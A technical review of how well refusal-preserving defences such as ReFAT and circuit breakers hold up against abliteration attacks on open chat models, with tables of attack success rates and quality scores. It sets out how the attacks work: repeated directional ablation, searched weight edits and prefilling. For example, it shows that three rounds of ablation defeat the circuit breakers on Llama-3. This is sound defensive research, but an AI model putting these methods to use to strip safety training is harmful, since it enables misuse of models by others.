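If utility is the MT-Bench score and τ is 5, none of the eight rounds against ReFAT qualifies, because the highest score after any of them is 4.40. The first round against the undefended model qualifies and gives 73%. ReFAT would look like an excellent defence if it were judged by repeated ablation alone.

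The searched edit probably overturns that judgement, although the evidence on quality is less direct because Muhamed and colleagues did not report MT-Bench scores after the edit. They did flag results where the chosen edit had greatly changed the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts, as measured by KL divergence. They flagged two other trained defences but not ReFAT. So the edited ReFAT model answered harmless prompts much as it had before, while complying with most harmful ones.

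### Why the edit might succeed where ablation fails

The single-round result is evidence against the explanation that ReFAT only moved the refusal signal to a new direction, because the attack estimated its directions on the ReFAT model and would have found the new one. A single backup direction is harder to rule out. The second round should have exposed it, but by then the model answered so badly that it might have failed to comply even without its refusal mechanism.

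The searched edit is more informative because it ended most refusals by removing only one direction from each matrix. After ReFAT, refusal in this model still depended on directions that an attacker can find and remove.

Another possibility is that the edit perturbs the model in a way that ReFAT training did not cover. The single-round attack closely resembles the training perturbation. Both use freshly estimated directions for each layer and, if Yu and colleagues trained with projection, as seems likely, both set the component along them to zero. The model's success against the retest's ablation therefore partly reflects training on nearly the same task.

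This similarity might also explain the collapse in quality. Since ReFAT ablates the direction only on harmful requests, the model could learn to treat the missing component as a sign of a harmful request. It would then refuse everything under ablation, including the questions in MT-Bench. Blanket refusal does produce very low scores on that test. Another edit that Muhamed and colleagues tried made Llama-3 refuse almost every prompt, and it scored 1.72. They don't say whether the answers behind the 2.46 score were refusals or nonsense, so this remains a guess. Counting refusals on harmless prompts under ablation would test it.

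A searched edit may not change the model's activations in the same way as the ablation used in training. Heretic changes only the matrices that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, so the token embeddings can still contribute along the removed direction. The blocks can also contribute, depending on the strength of the edit. If a block would have written 4 units along that direction, the edited block writes 2 at a strength of 0.5 and −2 at a strength of 1.5. It writes zero, as in training, only at a strength of exactly 1.

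The third explanation is that the best of 200 attempts is a harder test than a single attempt. Luck could explain some of this advantage, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high, but it can't explain the whole result. Muhamed and colleagues list 100 prompts for this test. If every edit had a true success rate of 5%, the best of 200 trials would typically score about 12%. The best score was 85.3%, so at least one edit must really have worked.

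The search may still have mattered by finding an unusually effective edit. The same procedure doesn't defeat every defence, since it reached 24.0% on circuit breakers and only 1.3% on RepBend, another method that changes how a model represents harmful content. For ReFAT, the paper gives only the highest result, so it's unclear how much the search mattered. It was hardly necessary if most of the other 199 trials also removed refusal, but essential if only a few did.

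The data make a simple change of direction an unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the kind of intervention or the search made the difference, because moving from ablation to the searched edit changed both at once. Testing one fixed weight edit on the same ReFAT model, or searching over run-time ablations, would have separated their effects.

The closest evidence suggests that the search is not the main reason. On a ReFAT version of Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.734 after a plain weight edit, compared with 0.801 for the undefended model. A Heretic search brought both models to 0.847. They still chose the best layer for the plain edit, and they used a different model that they had trained themselves, so the comparison with Llama-3 is rough.

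Muhamed and colleagues argue that ablating a separate direction in every layer is at least as strong an attack as ablating one selected direction, because it removes more. This seems doubtful for a model like the ReFAT one, because removing more can also damage the model more, and that damage can keep attack success low. An evaluator who used only the per-layer attack would have concluded that the ReFAT model was nearly immune.

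### Whether it was the same ReFAT

The ReFAT model in the retest differs from the one Yu and colleagues described, even before any attack on its activations or weights. Each cell below gives the undefended Llama-3 figure and then the ReFAT figure.

| Llama-3-8B (%) | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts | 97.2 → 97.6 | 94.8 → 60.4 |
| ASR, no attack | 10.4 → 7.6 | 3.8 → 0.0 |
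| ASR, GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 27.7 → 30.6 |
| ASR, PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 55.1 → 30.0 |
| ASR, one round of ablation | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.1 → 4.4 |

The XSTest gap is too large for scoring differences to explain. The undefended model lost only 2.4 points between the two tests, while the ReFAT model lost 37.2. Muhamed and colleagues did score more strictly, counting partial refusals against the model, and they used all 250 harmless prompts instead of 100 held-out ones. But using the full set should, if anything, have helped a model trained on the original data, which included 150 XSTest examples.

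The GCG results are a second reason to think that the models differ. GCG's success rates against the undefended model are nearly identical in the two papers, so the tests seem comparable. ReFAT halved GCG's success rate in the original paper, but in the retest GCG succeeded slightly more often against the ReFAT model than against the undefended one. The retested ReFAT model lacked the original's resistance to GCG, even though it refused far more harmless prompts. Differences in the attack setup could explain some of this, but different training is a more natural explanation.

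Muhamed and colleagues write in the paper's appendices that the Llama-3 comparison uses publicly released checkpoints (saved copies of trained weights) for all the trained defences, but they don't say where the ReFAT checkpoint came from. They also trained their own ReFAT version of Llama-3, with an adapter rank and batch size that match the original appendix, but say the main comparison did not use it. Since ReFAT has no public code release, the checkpoint in the comparison could be someone else's reimplementation.

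The 85.3% therefore comes from one ReFAT checkpoint of unknown origin and may not be representative. The checkpoint's heavy over-refusal suggests aggressive safety training, which might have made it harder to break than the original, but its weakness against GCG suggests that the training was less effective. Running the same search on the weights that Yu and colleagues trained would show how the original compares.

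### Standard ablation on five more models

Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT themselves on five other chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model they tried three values for the probability of ablating during training and kept the version with the lowest attack success under ablation. If its attack success still exceeded 50%, they trained it again for twice as many steps. They also tried settings proposed by Claude Opus 4.6, but none improved on the best earlier version. Choosing versions by attack success under ablation favours ReFAT in the ablation column below. MT-Bench scores are from before any attack.

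| Model | ASR under ablation (%), undefended → ReFAT | ASR with no attack (%), undefended → ReFAT | MT-Bench, undefended → ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 → 0.0 | 27.0 → 0.3 | 7.92 → 6.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 8.4 | 8.5 → 8.5 | 6.78 → 6.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 → 7.4 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 8.35 → 7.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 → 57.6 | 40.6 → 41.5 | 7.51 → 6.58 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 → 52.9 | 26.1 → 18.2 | 7.78 → 2.84 |

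ReFAT training seems to have failed on Mistral. With no attack, the ReFAT model answered 41.5% of harmful requests, about the same as the undefended model, and ablation raised this to 57.6%. For an earlier release of Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues had reduced the rate to 5.8% with no attack and 21.1% under ablation. The 57.6% is therefore stronger evidence of how hard ReFAT is to reproduce than of how well a successfully trained ReFAT model resists ablation.

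GLM-4 failed differently, in that the defence training cut its MT-Bench score from 7.78 to 2.84 and still left it vulnerable to ablation. The drop reflects poorer answers rather than over-refusal, since the model complied with 95.6% of harmless XSTest prompts.

Yi, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 look much better. They lose 0.7 to 1.3 points on MT-Bench, and their attack success changes little beyond what ablation tests would predict from a working defence. XSTest compliance fell by 8 points on Yi and 2.8 on Gemma-2, and rose by 2.4 on Qwen3, so ReFAT does not always cause over-refusal as heavy as the Llama-3 checkpoint's. But Muhamed and colleagues report no MT-Bench scores for these models under ablation, so the 0.0% on Yi could reflect robust refusal or the same collapse they found on Llama-3. They also report no searched weight edits against the ReFAT versions of these five models, so the contrast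 between 4.4% and 85.3% comes from the Llama-3 checkpoint alone.

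## The eight-model replication of ReFAT

Brugere and colleagues describe their 2026 evaluation of abliteration defences as the largest reported so far. They trained ReFAT on eight chat models and attacked each one with several kinds of weight edit, which Yu and colleagues had not done. Averaged over all models and attacks, ReFAT was worse than no defence, with a harm score of 0.586 compared with 0.499.

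The rebuilt ReFAT defence made most of the models more vulnerable, even to an attack that doesn't touch the refusal direction, so the training probably damaged refusal itself rather than just failing to protect it. The cause could be ReFAT or the way Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it.

### Seven defences and five attacks

The evaluation covers ReFAT, representation rerouting, LAT and four other defences. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) and AMRA defend against weight edits, while Booster defends against fine-tuning on harmful data. INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own method, makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate along the refusal direction.

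Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The plain edit is weight orthogonalization along one difference-in-means direction, and the affine edit adds an offset, following Marshall and colleagues. The third removes several directions, fitted to different regions of the harmful activations, and the fourth is a Heretic search. The fifth attack is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and has the model continue.

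For the first three edits, the attacker picks the most effective layer for each defended model separately. The attacker makes this choice using 40 prompts from the harm test itself, which gives the attack a slight advantage. Refusals are detected by searching for stock phrases, so an evasive answer can be scored as a successful attack.

Brugere and colleagues trained every defence three times on each model, with different random seeds. They then ran each of the first three edits three times on each trained copy, estimating the direction from a different sample of prompts each time. This gives nine measurements per edit and shows whether a result depends on the training seed or the prompt sample. The search and prefilling add three measurements each, for a total of 33 per defence and model.

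A StrongREJECT classifier scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1 on CatQA, a set of harmful questions that shares no prompts with the training data. The main evaluation excludes attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful data. In a side test on Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of this fine-tuning brought the score for every defence to within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727, with ReFAT at 0.769.

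### The composite score and degenerate models

To keep degenerate models from ranking well, Brugere and colleagues combine harm with measures of usefulness:

Composite = (1 − mean harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / undefended MMLU)

Mean harm gives the five attacks equal weight. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. Over-refusal is measured on harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. Taking the minimum of the three behavioural measures prevents a good score on one from hiding a bad score on another.

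AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B shows why this matters. Its harm scores under the five attacks were 0.046, 0.041, 0.064, 0.048 and 0.117, which average 0.063. This was the lowest mean harm of any defence on that model. But its coherence was 0.538, its directness 0.527 and its score for avoiding over-refusal 0.670, so the middle factor is 0.527. Its MMLU accuracy was 0.663, compared with 0.782 for the undefended model, a ratio of 0.848. The composite is therefore

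0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.419

The undefended model scored 0.470. AMRA ranked first on harm but seventh of eight on the composite, because nearly half of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant. Its composite score also varied widely between training seeds, so some copies may have worked much better than others.

Other defences reached low harm in different ways. On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT had a mean harm of 0.003 but refused 87% of harmless requests. The same model trained with ART often replied that it didn't understand the question, and it was also evasive about harmless questions. Brugere and colleagues ran two refusal detectors on its answers to 500 harmful prompts. A search for stock phrases found 8 refusals, while a judge model found 186, and most of the difference came from 163 evasive answers. When they asked the model to continue after each of those answers, or repeated the request,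 they got no harmful replies.

An experiment on INSEP shows the same effect within one method. Removing the training term that preserves helpful answers lowered mean harm on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.056 to 0.031, which by itself would look like an improvement, but it also lowered coherence from 1.000 to 0.587.

The results give one value per defence rather than one per attack, so the composite's behavioural measures seem to describe each defended model before the attack. They would therefore miss a model that works normally until an edit makes it incoherent, as happened to the ReFAT version of Llama-3 under run-time ablation in Muhamed and colleagues' test.

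### ReFAT's scores

The table lists the models from most to least vulnerable without a defence. Each cell gives the undefended score and then the ReFAT score. Mean harm is the average over the five attacks.

| Model | Mean harm | Harm under prefilling | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.734 → 0.598 | 0.773 → 0.636 | 0.251 → 0.373 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.642 → 0.560 | 0.475 → 0.500 | 0.339 → 0.417 |
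| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.600 → 0.530 | 0.448 → 0.486 | 0.376 → 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.504 → 0.696 | 0.101 → 0.528 | 0.470 → 0.292 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.465 → 0.553 | 0.289 → 0.528 | 0.512 → 0.426 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.448 → 0.607 | 0.442 → 0.682 | 0.527 → 0.379 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.311 → 0.694 | 0.090 → 0.511 | 0.618 → 0.293 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.283 → 0.450 | 0.090 → 0.149 | 0.660 → 0.512 |

ReFAT's composite score was lower than the undefended model's on five of the eight models. The low scores come entirely from the ReFAT versions answering harmful questions. Every ReFAT version kept its MMLU accuracy within a point of the undefended model's, and at least 97% of its answers were coherent and direct. None refused more than about 7% of harmless requests.

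ReFAT helped the three models that were initially most vulnerable and hurt the other five. Mean harm ranged from 0.28 to 0.73 without a defence but only from 0.45 to 0.70 with ReFAT. One explanation is that fine-tuning on the same data replaced the refusal behaviour each developer had trained with similar, mediocre behaviour in all eight models. That would improve Mistral-7B, which refuses poorly, but weaken Phi-4. The changes are too large to be noise between training runs, since the standard error of ReFAT's composite was below 0.03 on every model.

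The averages by attack show where the extra harm came from.

| Attack | Mean harm, undefended | Mean harm, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain edit | 0.455 | 0.643 |
| Affine edit | 0.462 | 0.563 |
| Several directions | 0.418 | 0.518 |
| Searched edit | 0.820 | 0.704 |
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.503 |

Only the searched edit did less harm to the ReFAT models. Its score fell on six models, stayed at 0.847 on Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.563 to 0.835 on OLMo-2-13B. But the search results are noisy. Brugere and colleagues report 0.847 for the undefended Qwen2.5-7B in their main results and 0.678 for the same model in a later comparison. The average gain of 0.116 over eight models is probably real, but it is smaller than that gap.

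ReFAT did worse than no defence on the average over attacks, but slightly better under the worst attack on each model. The worst attack matters more because an attacker with enough time can try every attack and keep the best result. Averaged over the eight models, harm under the worst attack was 0.756 with ReFAT and 0.820 without it. A composite based on the worst attack was higher with ReFAT on seven of the eight models, although the difference on Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.002.

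The search took 4 to 21 times as long as the plain edit in these tests. The extra time was worthwhile on undefended models, because the plain edit had little effect on some of them. On Phi-4, for example, the plain edit reached only 0.097. On the ReFAT version of Phi-4 it reached 0.819, so the search wasn't needed.

### Signs that refusal was weaker before any edit

After ReFAT, harm under prefilling rose on seven of the eight models, and on Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.101 to 0.528. Prefilling doesn't remove a direction, so there is no obvious reason for a defence against ablation to affect it. A general weakening of refusal would explain the rise, but a refusal direction that had moved, or that an attacker could estimate more accurately, would not.

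The over-refusal scores fit the same explanation. Safety training that works usually raises the over-refusal rate or leaves it unchanged, but in four of the five models whose composite fell, the ReFAT version refused fewer harmless requests than the original. On Phi-4, the rate fell from 10.3% to 4.3%.

On the undefended Gemma-2-2B, harm after the plain edit was only 0.121, perhaps because Gemma 2's learned scaling can reintroduce the refusal direction into the residual stream. ReFAT trains small adapters on the weight matrices and leaves the scaling factors unchanged, so the edit should have been about as imprecise on the ReFAT version, but harm rose to 0.570.

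Brugere and colleagues report no harm scores for unattacked models, though this would be a simple and direct check of how often the ReFAT versions refused ordinary harmful requests. If those models already answered many such requests, the scores under weight edits would mostly measure failed safety training and would be weak evidence of whether an edit can undo ReFAT. The missing scores also weaken the earlier comparison with Llama-3, because the 0.734 that a plain edit reached on the ReFAT version of Qwen2.5-7B is poor evidence that the same kind of edit would have worked on the Llama-3 checkpoint without a search.

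Brugere and colleagues tried to repair the weakness to prefilling by adding a training term that teaches the model to refuse even after a compliant opening. Harm under prefilling on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.532 to 0.199, which is still about twice the undefended score.

### What the reimplementation changed

Because ReFAT has no public code, Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Most of the settings they list match the original, including the ablation probability, the share of layers, the learning rate, and a fresh estimate of the direction every four steps. However, they trained on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety, and Alpaca's short instructions instead of the circuit-breaker dataset and the XSTest examples.

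The training data could matter a great deal, because a model trained with ReFAT learns to refuse by imitating the refusals in that data. If those refusals are vague or inconsistent, training may make a model that already refused well refuse less well. Earlier work cited by Brugere and colleagues reports that fine-tuning can also compromise safety unintentionally. Using three training seeds doesn't protect against either problem, because all three runs share the same data and code.

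Too little training is a less likely cause. The published learning rate for ART was too low for the adapters in this evaluation, and Brugere and colleagues raised it on two models. ReFAT used the same low rate throughout. However, Yu and colleagues had also used that rate with adapters, and the fivefold rise under prefilling on Qwen2.5-7B shows that training changed that model considerably.

Brugere and colleagues also searched for better settings, training 100 versions of ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B. The best of the search's three top-ranked versions had a composite of 0.398, up from 0.291 with the default settings. The undefended model scored 0.503 in the same comparison. Harm under the affine edit fell from 0.769 to 0.363, but harm under prefilling rose from 0.528 to 0.596.

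This makes a poor choice of ablation settings an unlikely explanation, at least on this model. The search didn't vary the data or the learning rate, so it doesn't test those explanations. It also ranked versions by a score that took less compute but included only two of the five attacks, so it may have missed a version with a better composite score.

The replication lacked the original test's control, ordinary refusal training on the same data without ablation, because its search only tried ablation probabilities from 0.3 to 1. If ordinary refusal training on BeaverTails and Alpaca also raised harm under prefilling to about 0.5, the data or the fine-tuning would be the cause. Otherwise, ablation during training would be the likely cause, which would be a serious problem for ReFAT.

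### The evaluators' own defence

The group that rebuilt ReFAT was also proposing a competitor, INSEP, which had the highest composite on all eight models. They chose INSEP's training data by experiment and used a higher learning rate for INSEP on two of the models, but did neither for ReFAT in the main comparison. This is common when researchers test rival methods and doesn't imply bad faith. But their ReFAT baseline scored below no defence on five models, which is a reason to look for a fault in it before ranking anything against it.

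The scoring may also favour INSEP, which trains specifically against prefilling. Even with prefilling left out, however, ReFAT does worse than no defence. Its average composite over the four weight edits is 0.371, compared with 0.432 for the undefended models, and it scores lower on five of the eight models.

Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers estimate the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training data, since both draw on AdvBench, BeaverTails, HarmBench and Alpaca. They also did not test an attacker who optimizes the direction on the defended model instead of averaging activations. Both limitations would tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. The rebuilt ReFAT uses two of the same sources, so the overlap should have helped it too and can't explain its poor scores.

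### How the result fits the earlier tests

The three groups' ReFAT models behaved very differently. The original models refused most harmful requests and answered nearly all harmless ones. The Llama-3 checkpoint in Muhamed and colleagues' main comparison also refused many harmless requests. The models in the eight-model evaluation answered harmless requests well but probably refused too few harmful ones.

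Yu and colleagues tested only one of the eight models, Mistral-7B, and they used an earlier release. All three groups trained a release of Mistral-7B with ReFAT, so it gives the closest comparison. ReFAT lowered attack success under ablation by 64.5 points in the original test but by only 28.7 in Muhamed and colleagues' version. In the eight-model evaluation, it lowered harm under the plain edit from 0.720 to 0.588. The attacks and measures differ, but ReFAT helped in all three tests, and it helped much less when someone other than its developers trained the model.

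Muhamed and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT on Yi, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 with good results under run-time ablation, but the method seems easy to get wrong. A related defence, DeepRefusal, suggests why. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an extension of ReFAT that adds prefilled openings to the training and ablates the direction at random layers and token positions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced DeepRefusal, found in tests on Llama-3-8B that ablating too rarely leaves a model undertrained against attacks, while ablating too often makes it refuse far too many harmless requests. If ReFAT is similarly sensitive, the same setting could make one model overcautious and another permissive.

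The same paper also tried two features of ReFAT: using a separate direction for each layer and recomputing directions during training. But a single fixed direction, combined with prefilled openings, gave the best balance of robustness and general ability. This is surprising, because a model trained against a fixed direction could move its refusal signal elsewhere. It suggests that the details central to ReFAT's rationale aren't necessarily the ones that matter most in practice.

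For developers considering ReFAT, the eight-model result is mainly a warning about following the published recipe with different data. They could see normal benchmark scores and little over-refusal, then release a model that is easier to misuse than the original. Measuring refusal on plain harmful requests and under prefilling, before and after training, would probably reveal the problem with little effort. The result is much weaker evidence about a correctly trained ReFAT model. To settle how such a model responds to the same weight edits, someone would have to apply them to Yu and colleagues' own weights or to a version trained on their data.

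## Circuit breakers and the direction they may depend on

Unlike ReFAT, which is designed to preserve refusal, circuit breakers are designed to work after refusal fails. They corrupt the activations that lead a model to produce harmful text, so that a model that has been jailbroken or edited to comply produces nonsense. If the corruption doesn't depend on a direction that an attacker can find, abliteration should not make the model produce harmful text.

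The published tests don't support the claim that circuit breakers are completely independent of the refusal direction. Several rerouted models resisted the simplest method of removing the direction but gave harmful answers after a stronger or different one. On other models, rerouting had almost no effect even before any removal.

### The two losses

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced representation rerouting in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They argue that refusal training leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach those states. Representation rerouting changes them directly, whatever prompt led to them.

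The training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers that an uncensored model wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest examples. For a model that already refuses well, such as Llama-3, the retain set also includes refusals of harmful requests. To get past such a model's refusals during training, Zou and colleagues also used harmful answers without the requests that led to them.

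Let h be an activation vector in the frozen original model and k the corresponding vector in the model under training, for the same text. The two losses are

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, k)) on the circuit-breaker set

L_retain = ‖h − k‖ on the retain set

The rerouting loss falls to zero once the new vector is at right angles to the old one. For example, if the old vector is h = (3, 4, 0) and the new one is k = (4, 3, 0), their cosine is 24/25, so the loss is 0.96. Moving k to (−4, 3, 0) brings the loss to 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4, 0), makes the cosine −1, but the loss stays at 0. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of k, so (−40, 30, 0) gives 0 as well. The retain loss is the distance between the two vectors, so it penalizes any change.

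At step t of T, the training minimizes

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α(t/2T) L_retain

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150. The weights on the rerouting and retain losses were therefore 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. The early steps mostly disrupt harmful activations, and the later ones put more weight on keeping the rest unchanged. The two losses can still differ in influence when their weights are equal, because the rerouting loss can't exceed 1 while the retain loss has no upper limit.

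Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained low-rank adapters on every linear matrix from layer 0 to layer 20. The layers after 20 keep their original weights but receive vectors unlike those they normally process, which is probably why the text becomes incoherent. Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

They checked the effect by giving Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training began to change sharply while the model was still processing that opening. The activations also often became much longer, which the loss allows but doesn't require. For one prompt on Mistral, the disruption began only after the model had started writing.

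### The original tests

Each cell shows the attack success rate for the original chat model, then for the rerouted one, as scored by the HarmBench classifier with manual checks.

| ASR (%) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 4.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 → 2.5 | 88.7 → 11.2 |
| PAIR | 18.7 → 7.5 | 69.5 → 23.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 → 3.3 | 95.0 → 4.9 |
| Optimized input embeddings | 80.4 → 9.6 | 92.1 → 15.7 |
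| Added direction | 91.2 → 8.7 | 73.7 → 6.2 |

Rerouting did little harm to ordinary use. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. For the rerouted models, Zou and colleagues counted improbable text as a refusal, along with the usual refusal phrases, because these models can produce gibberish instead of an answer.

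The attack in the last row of the table is the closest the paper comes to testing abliteration. It finds the main direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at each layer, then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations to push the model towards compliance. The attack worked on 91.2% of requests to the original Llama-3 but only 8.7% of requests to the version trained with representation rerouting.

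Adding a vector moves harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount, so the gap between them remains, whereas projection removes it. If rerouting depends on detecting harmfulness along this direction, an added vector may leave enough information for it to work. The 8.7% is therefore good evidence that rerouting can stop a model that no longer refuses, but weak evidence that it would withstand directional ablation.

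### Does rerouting need a direction?

A rerouted model has to change its activations a lot on harmful text and very little on harmless text. The adapters can do this only if the activations they receive already differ between the two, and in ordinary chat models this difference is easy to detect. Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same two sets of text and stopped the model whenever the probe flagged a token. Across five test conditions, this alone reduced average attack success on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction. If the adapters rely on a similar direction, removing it should also disable the rerouting.

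But a model need not use every direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. In an undefended Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues computed a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, slightly better than the difference-in-means direction did. Removing the difference-in-means direction raised harm from 0.08 to 0.54, but removing the perfectly separating direction raised it only to 0.40. That direction already separated the prompts at the model's first layer, so it probably reflects their content rather than the decision to refuse. The success of a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that rerouting has a single point of failure.

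Rerouting also has more chances to act than refusal does. An attacker usually estimates the refusal direction from prompts, but the training applied the rerouting loss to answers as well, so even if an edit hides the harmfulness of a request, the model's own harmful words could trigger the disruption a few tokens later. The trigger may also vary with the subject. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category and depended elsewhere on how closely the test resembled the training text. Training on cybercrime alone generalized less well than training on a broad category of illegal activities. If all rerouting relied on one shared signal for harmfulness, the choice of category should have mattered less.

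Directional ablation can help show whether rerouting depends on one direction, several, or none that can be removed. If it depends on one, a single accurate removal should restore harmful answers. If it depends on several, an attacker should need several removals. If it depends on none, repeated removal should damage the model without making it comply.

### Repeated removal on Llama-3-8B

Muhamed and colleagues ran their three attacks on the publicly released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. One round of ablation succeeded on only 1.1% of harmful requests, the lowest rate among the six trained defences they compared on this model. The searched weight edit reached 24.0%, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model, and repeated re-estimation was far more effective.

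| Round | ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 32 | 7.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 32 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 75 | 7.11 |
| 4 | 72 | 7.09 |
| 5 | 69 | 6.53 |
| 6 | 66 | 6.49 |
| 7 | 63 | 6.29 |
| 8 | 65 | 5.90 |

By the third round, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on the circuit-breaker model, about as often as a single round did on the undefended model (73%). The attacker therefore needed two more rounds, at about two minutes of computing each, and the resulting model scored roughly a third of a point below the undefended model's 7.47 on MT-Bench. It still answered ordinary questions well, whereas the ReFAT model's MT-Bench score was 3.46 when the attack reached 60%. This is the strongest evidence that rerouting depends on directions an attacker can remove.

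The 32% with no attack is strangely high, because Zou and colleagues measured 1.2% on their rerouted Llama-3, and the undefended model scored only 2% here. The choice of judge is a likely cause. LlamaGuard-2 was the only judge for the repeated attack, while three judges gave the circuit-breaker model an average of 11.3% with no attack. If the requests were similar, the other two judges must have averaged about 1%. LlamaGuard-2 probably flags answers that start to comply and then become incoherent, which a rerouted model would often produce.

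Some of the 75% may therefore be text that looks unsafe but is of no use to an attacker. The rise from 32% is still too large to dismiss. The good MT-Bench score makes general incoherence unlikely, but the model could still be incoherent only on harmful subjects. Scoring the third-round answers with StrongREJECT would show whether they are useful to an attacker.

The first round is just as odd, since it lowered attack success from 32% to 0%, and removing a refusal direction shouldn't make a model safer. Answer quality fell to 5.40, then recovered to 7.19 when the second round removed still more. The first removal seems to have disrupted the model in a way that the second partly undid.

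One explanation is that rerouting distorts the attacker's first estimate of the refusal direction. Suppose that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 3 units along the refusal direction, and that rerouting shifts them by another 30 units in a perpendicular direction. The shift dominates the difference in means, whose cosine with the refusal direction is 3/√909, or about 0.1. Ablating that difference would leave 99% of the refusal signal in place. A second estimate, made after removing the shift, could find the refusal direction. Rerouting may accidentally produce a distortion like the one that the decoy defence proposed by Muhamed and colleagues is designed to create.

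This would explain why success came only after several rounds, but it is true only if the shifts for different prompts point in roughly the same direction, which the rerouting loss doesn't require. The shifts must also occur at the end of the prompt, where the attacker measures activations. Llama-3's retain set includes refusals, which should have limited changes there. Comparing the first estimate with the original model's refusal direction would test this explanation.

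The searched edit's 24.0% also suggests that removing one direction isn't enough, because the edit removes one direction from each matrix while three rounds of ablation remove three per layer. On ReFAT the searched edit did better than ablation, reaching 85.3% compared with at most 9% for the first six rounds. An evaluator who ran only the searched edit would therefore have ranked circuit breakers above ReFAT, and running only repeated ablation would have reversed that ranking.

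### Five retrained models

Muhamed and colleagues trained circuit breakers on five more models and tested one round of ablation on each. The attack success rates are averages over three judges, and the MT-Bench scores were measured before any attack. Each cell gives the undefended model's result first, then the rerouted model's.

| Model | ASR, no attack (%) | ASR under ablation (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
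| Llama-3-8B (released) | 3.8 → 11.3 | 85.1 → 1.1 | 7.89 → 7.73 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 27.0 → 50.3 | 84.9 → 0.0 | 7.92 → 7.93 |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.1 → 8.5 | 87.0 → 6.5 | 7.78 → 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 → 0.0 | 86.3 → 35.2 | 7.51 → 7.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 → 1.3 | 66.5 → 65.0 | 8.35 → 8.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 → 10.7 | 90.7 → 77.6 | 6.78 → 6.85 |

The training seems to have had almost no effect on Gemma-2. Every figure is close to that of the undefended model, and compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell only from 80.4% to 79.2%. The 65.0% is therefore poor evidence that ablation can defeat a working circuit breaker. Qwen3 is similar, although its 77.6% is somewhat below the undefended model's 90.7%.

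Mistral's failure is more informative because the training had clearly worked. The rerouted model gave no harmful answers without an attack and kept its general ability. One round of ablation then raised attack success to 35.2%. This is well below the undefended model's 86.3%, but it means that a substantial part of the protection depended on a single set of estimated directions. On GLM-4, ablation succeeded on only 6.5% of requests, fewer than with no attack. Muhamed and colleagues don't report the repeated attack or the searched edit for these five rerouted models, so GLM-4 may still have the same weakness as Llama-3.

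The rerouted Yi answered 50.3% of harmful requests with no attack, nearly twice the undefended rate. An attacker would therefore have no reason to ablate anything, even though Yi's 0.0% looks like the best result in the table. LlamaGuard-2 can't be the only cause of the high rate this time, because one judge out of three can contribute at most 33.3 points to the average.

It is unclear whether ablation made Yi refuse or produce broken text, but broken text seems more likely. There is no obvious reason why removing a refusal direction would make a model that answered half of these requests start refusing them, and on Llama-3 a similar drop in attack success came with a sharp loss of answer quality. The rerouted Yi's MT-Bench score of 7.93 doesn't help because it was measured before ablation. As with ReFAT, Muhamed and colleagues kept the version with the lowest attack success under ablation,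 which would favour one that breaks when ablated. With RepBend, attack success on Yi also fell, from 44.3% before ablation to 0.0% after it. Reading the ablated model's answers to a few harmless questions would probably show whether it was refusing or broken.

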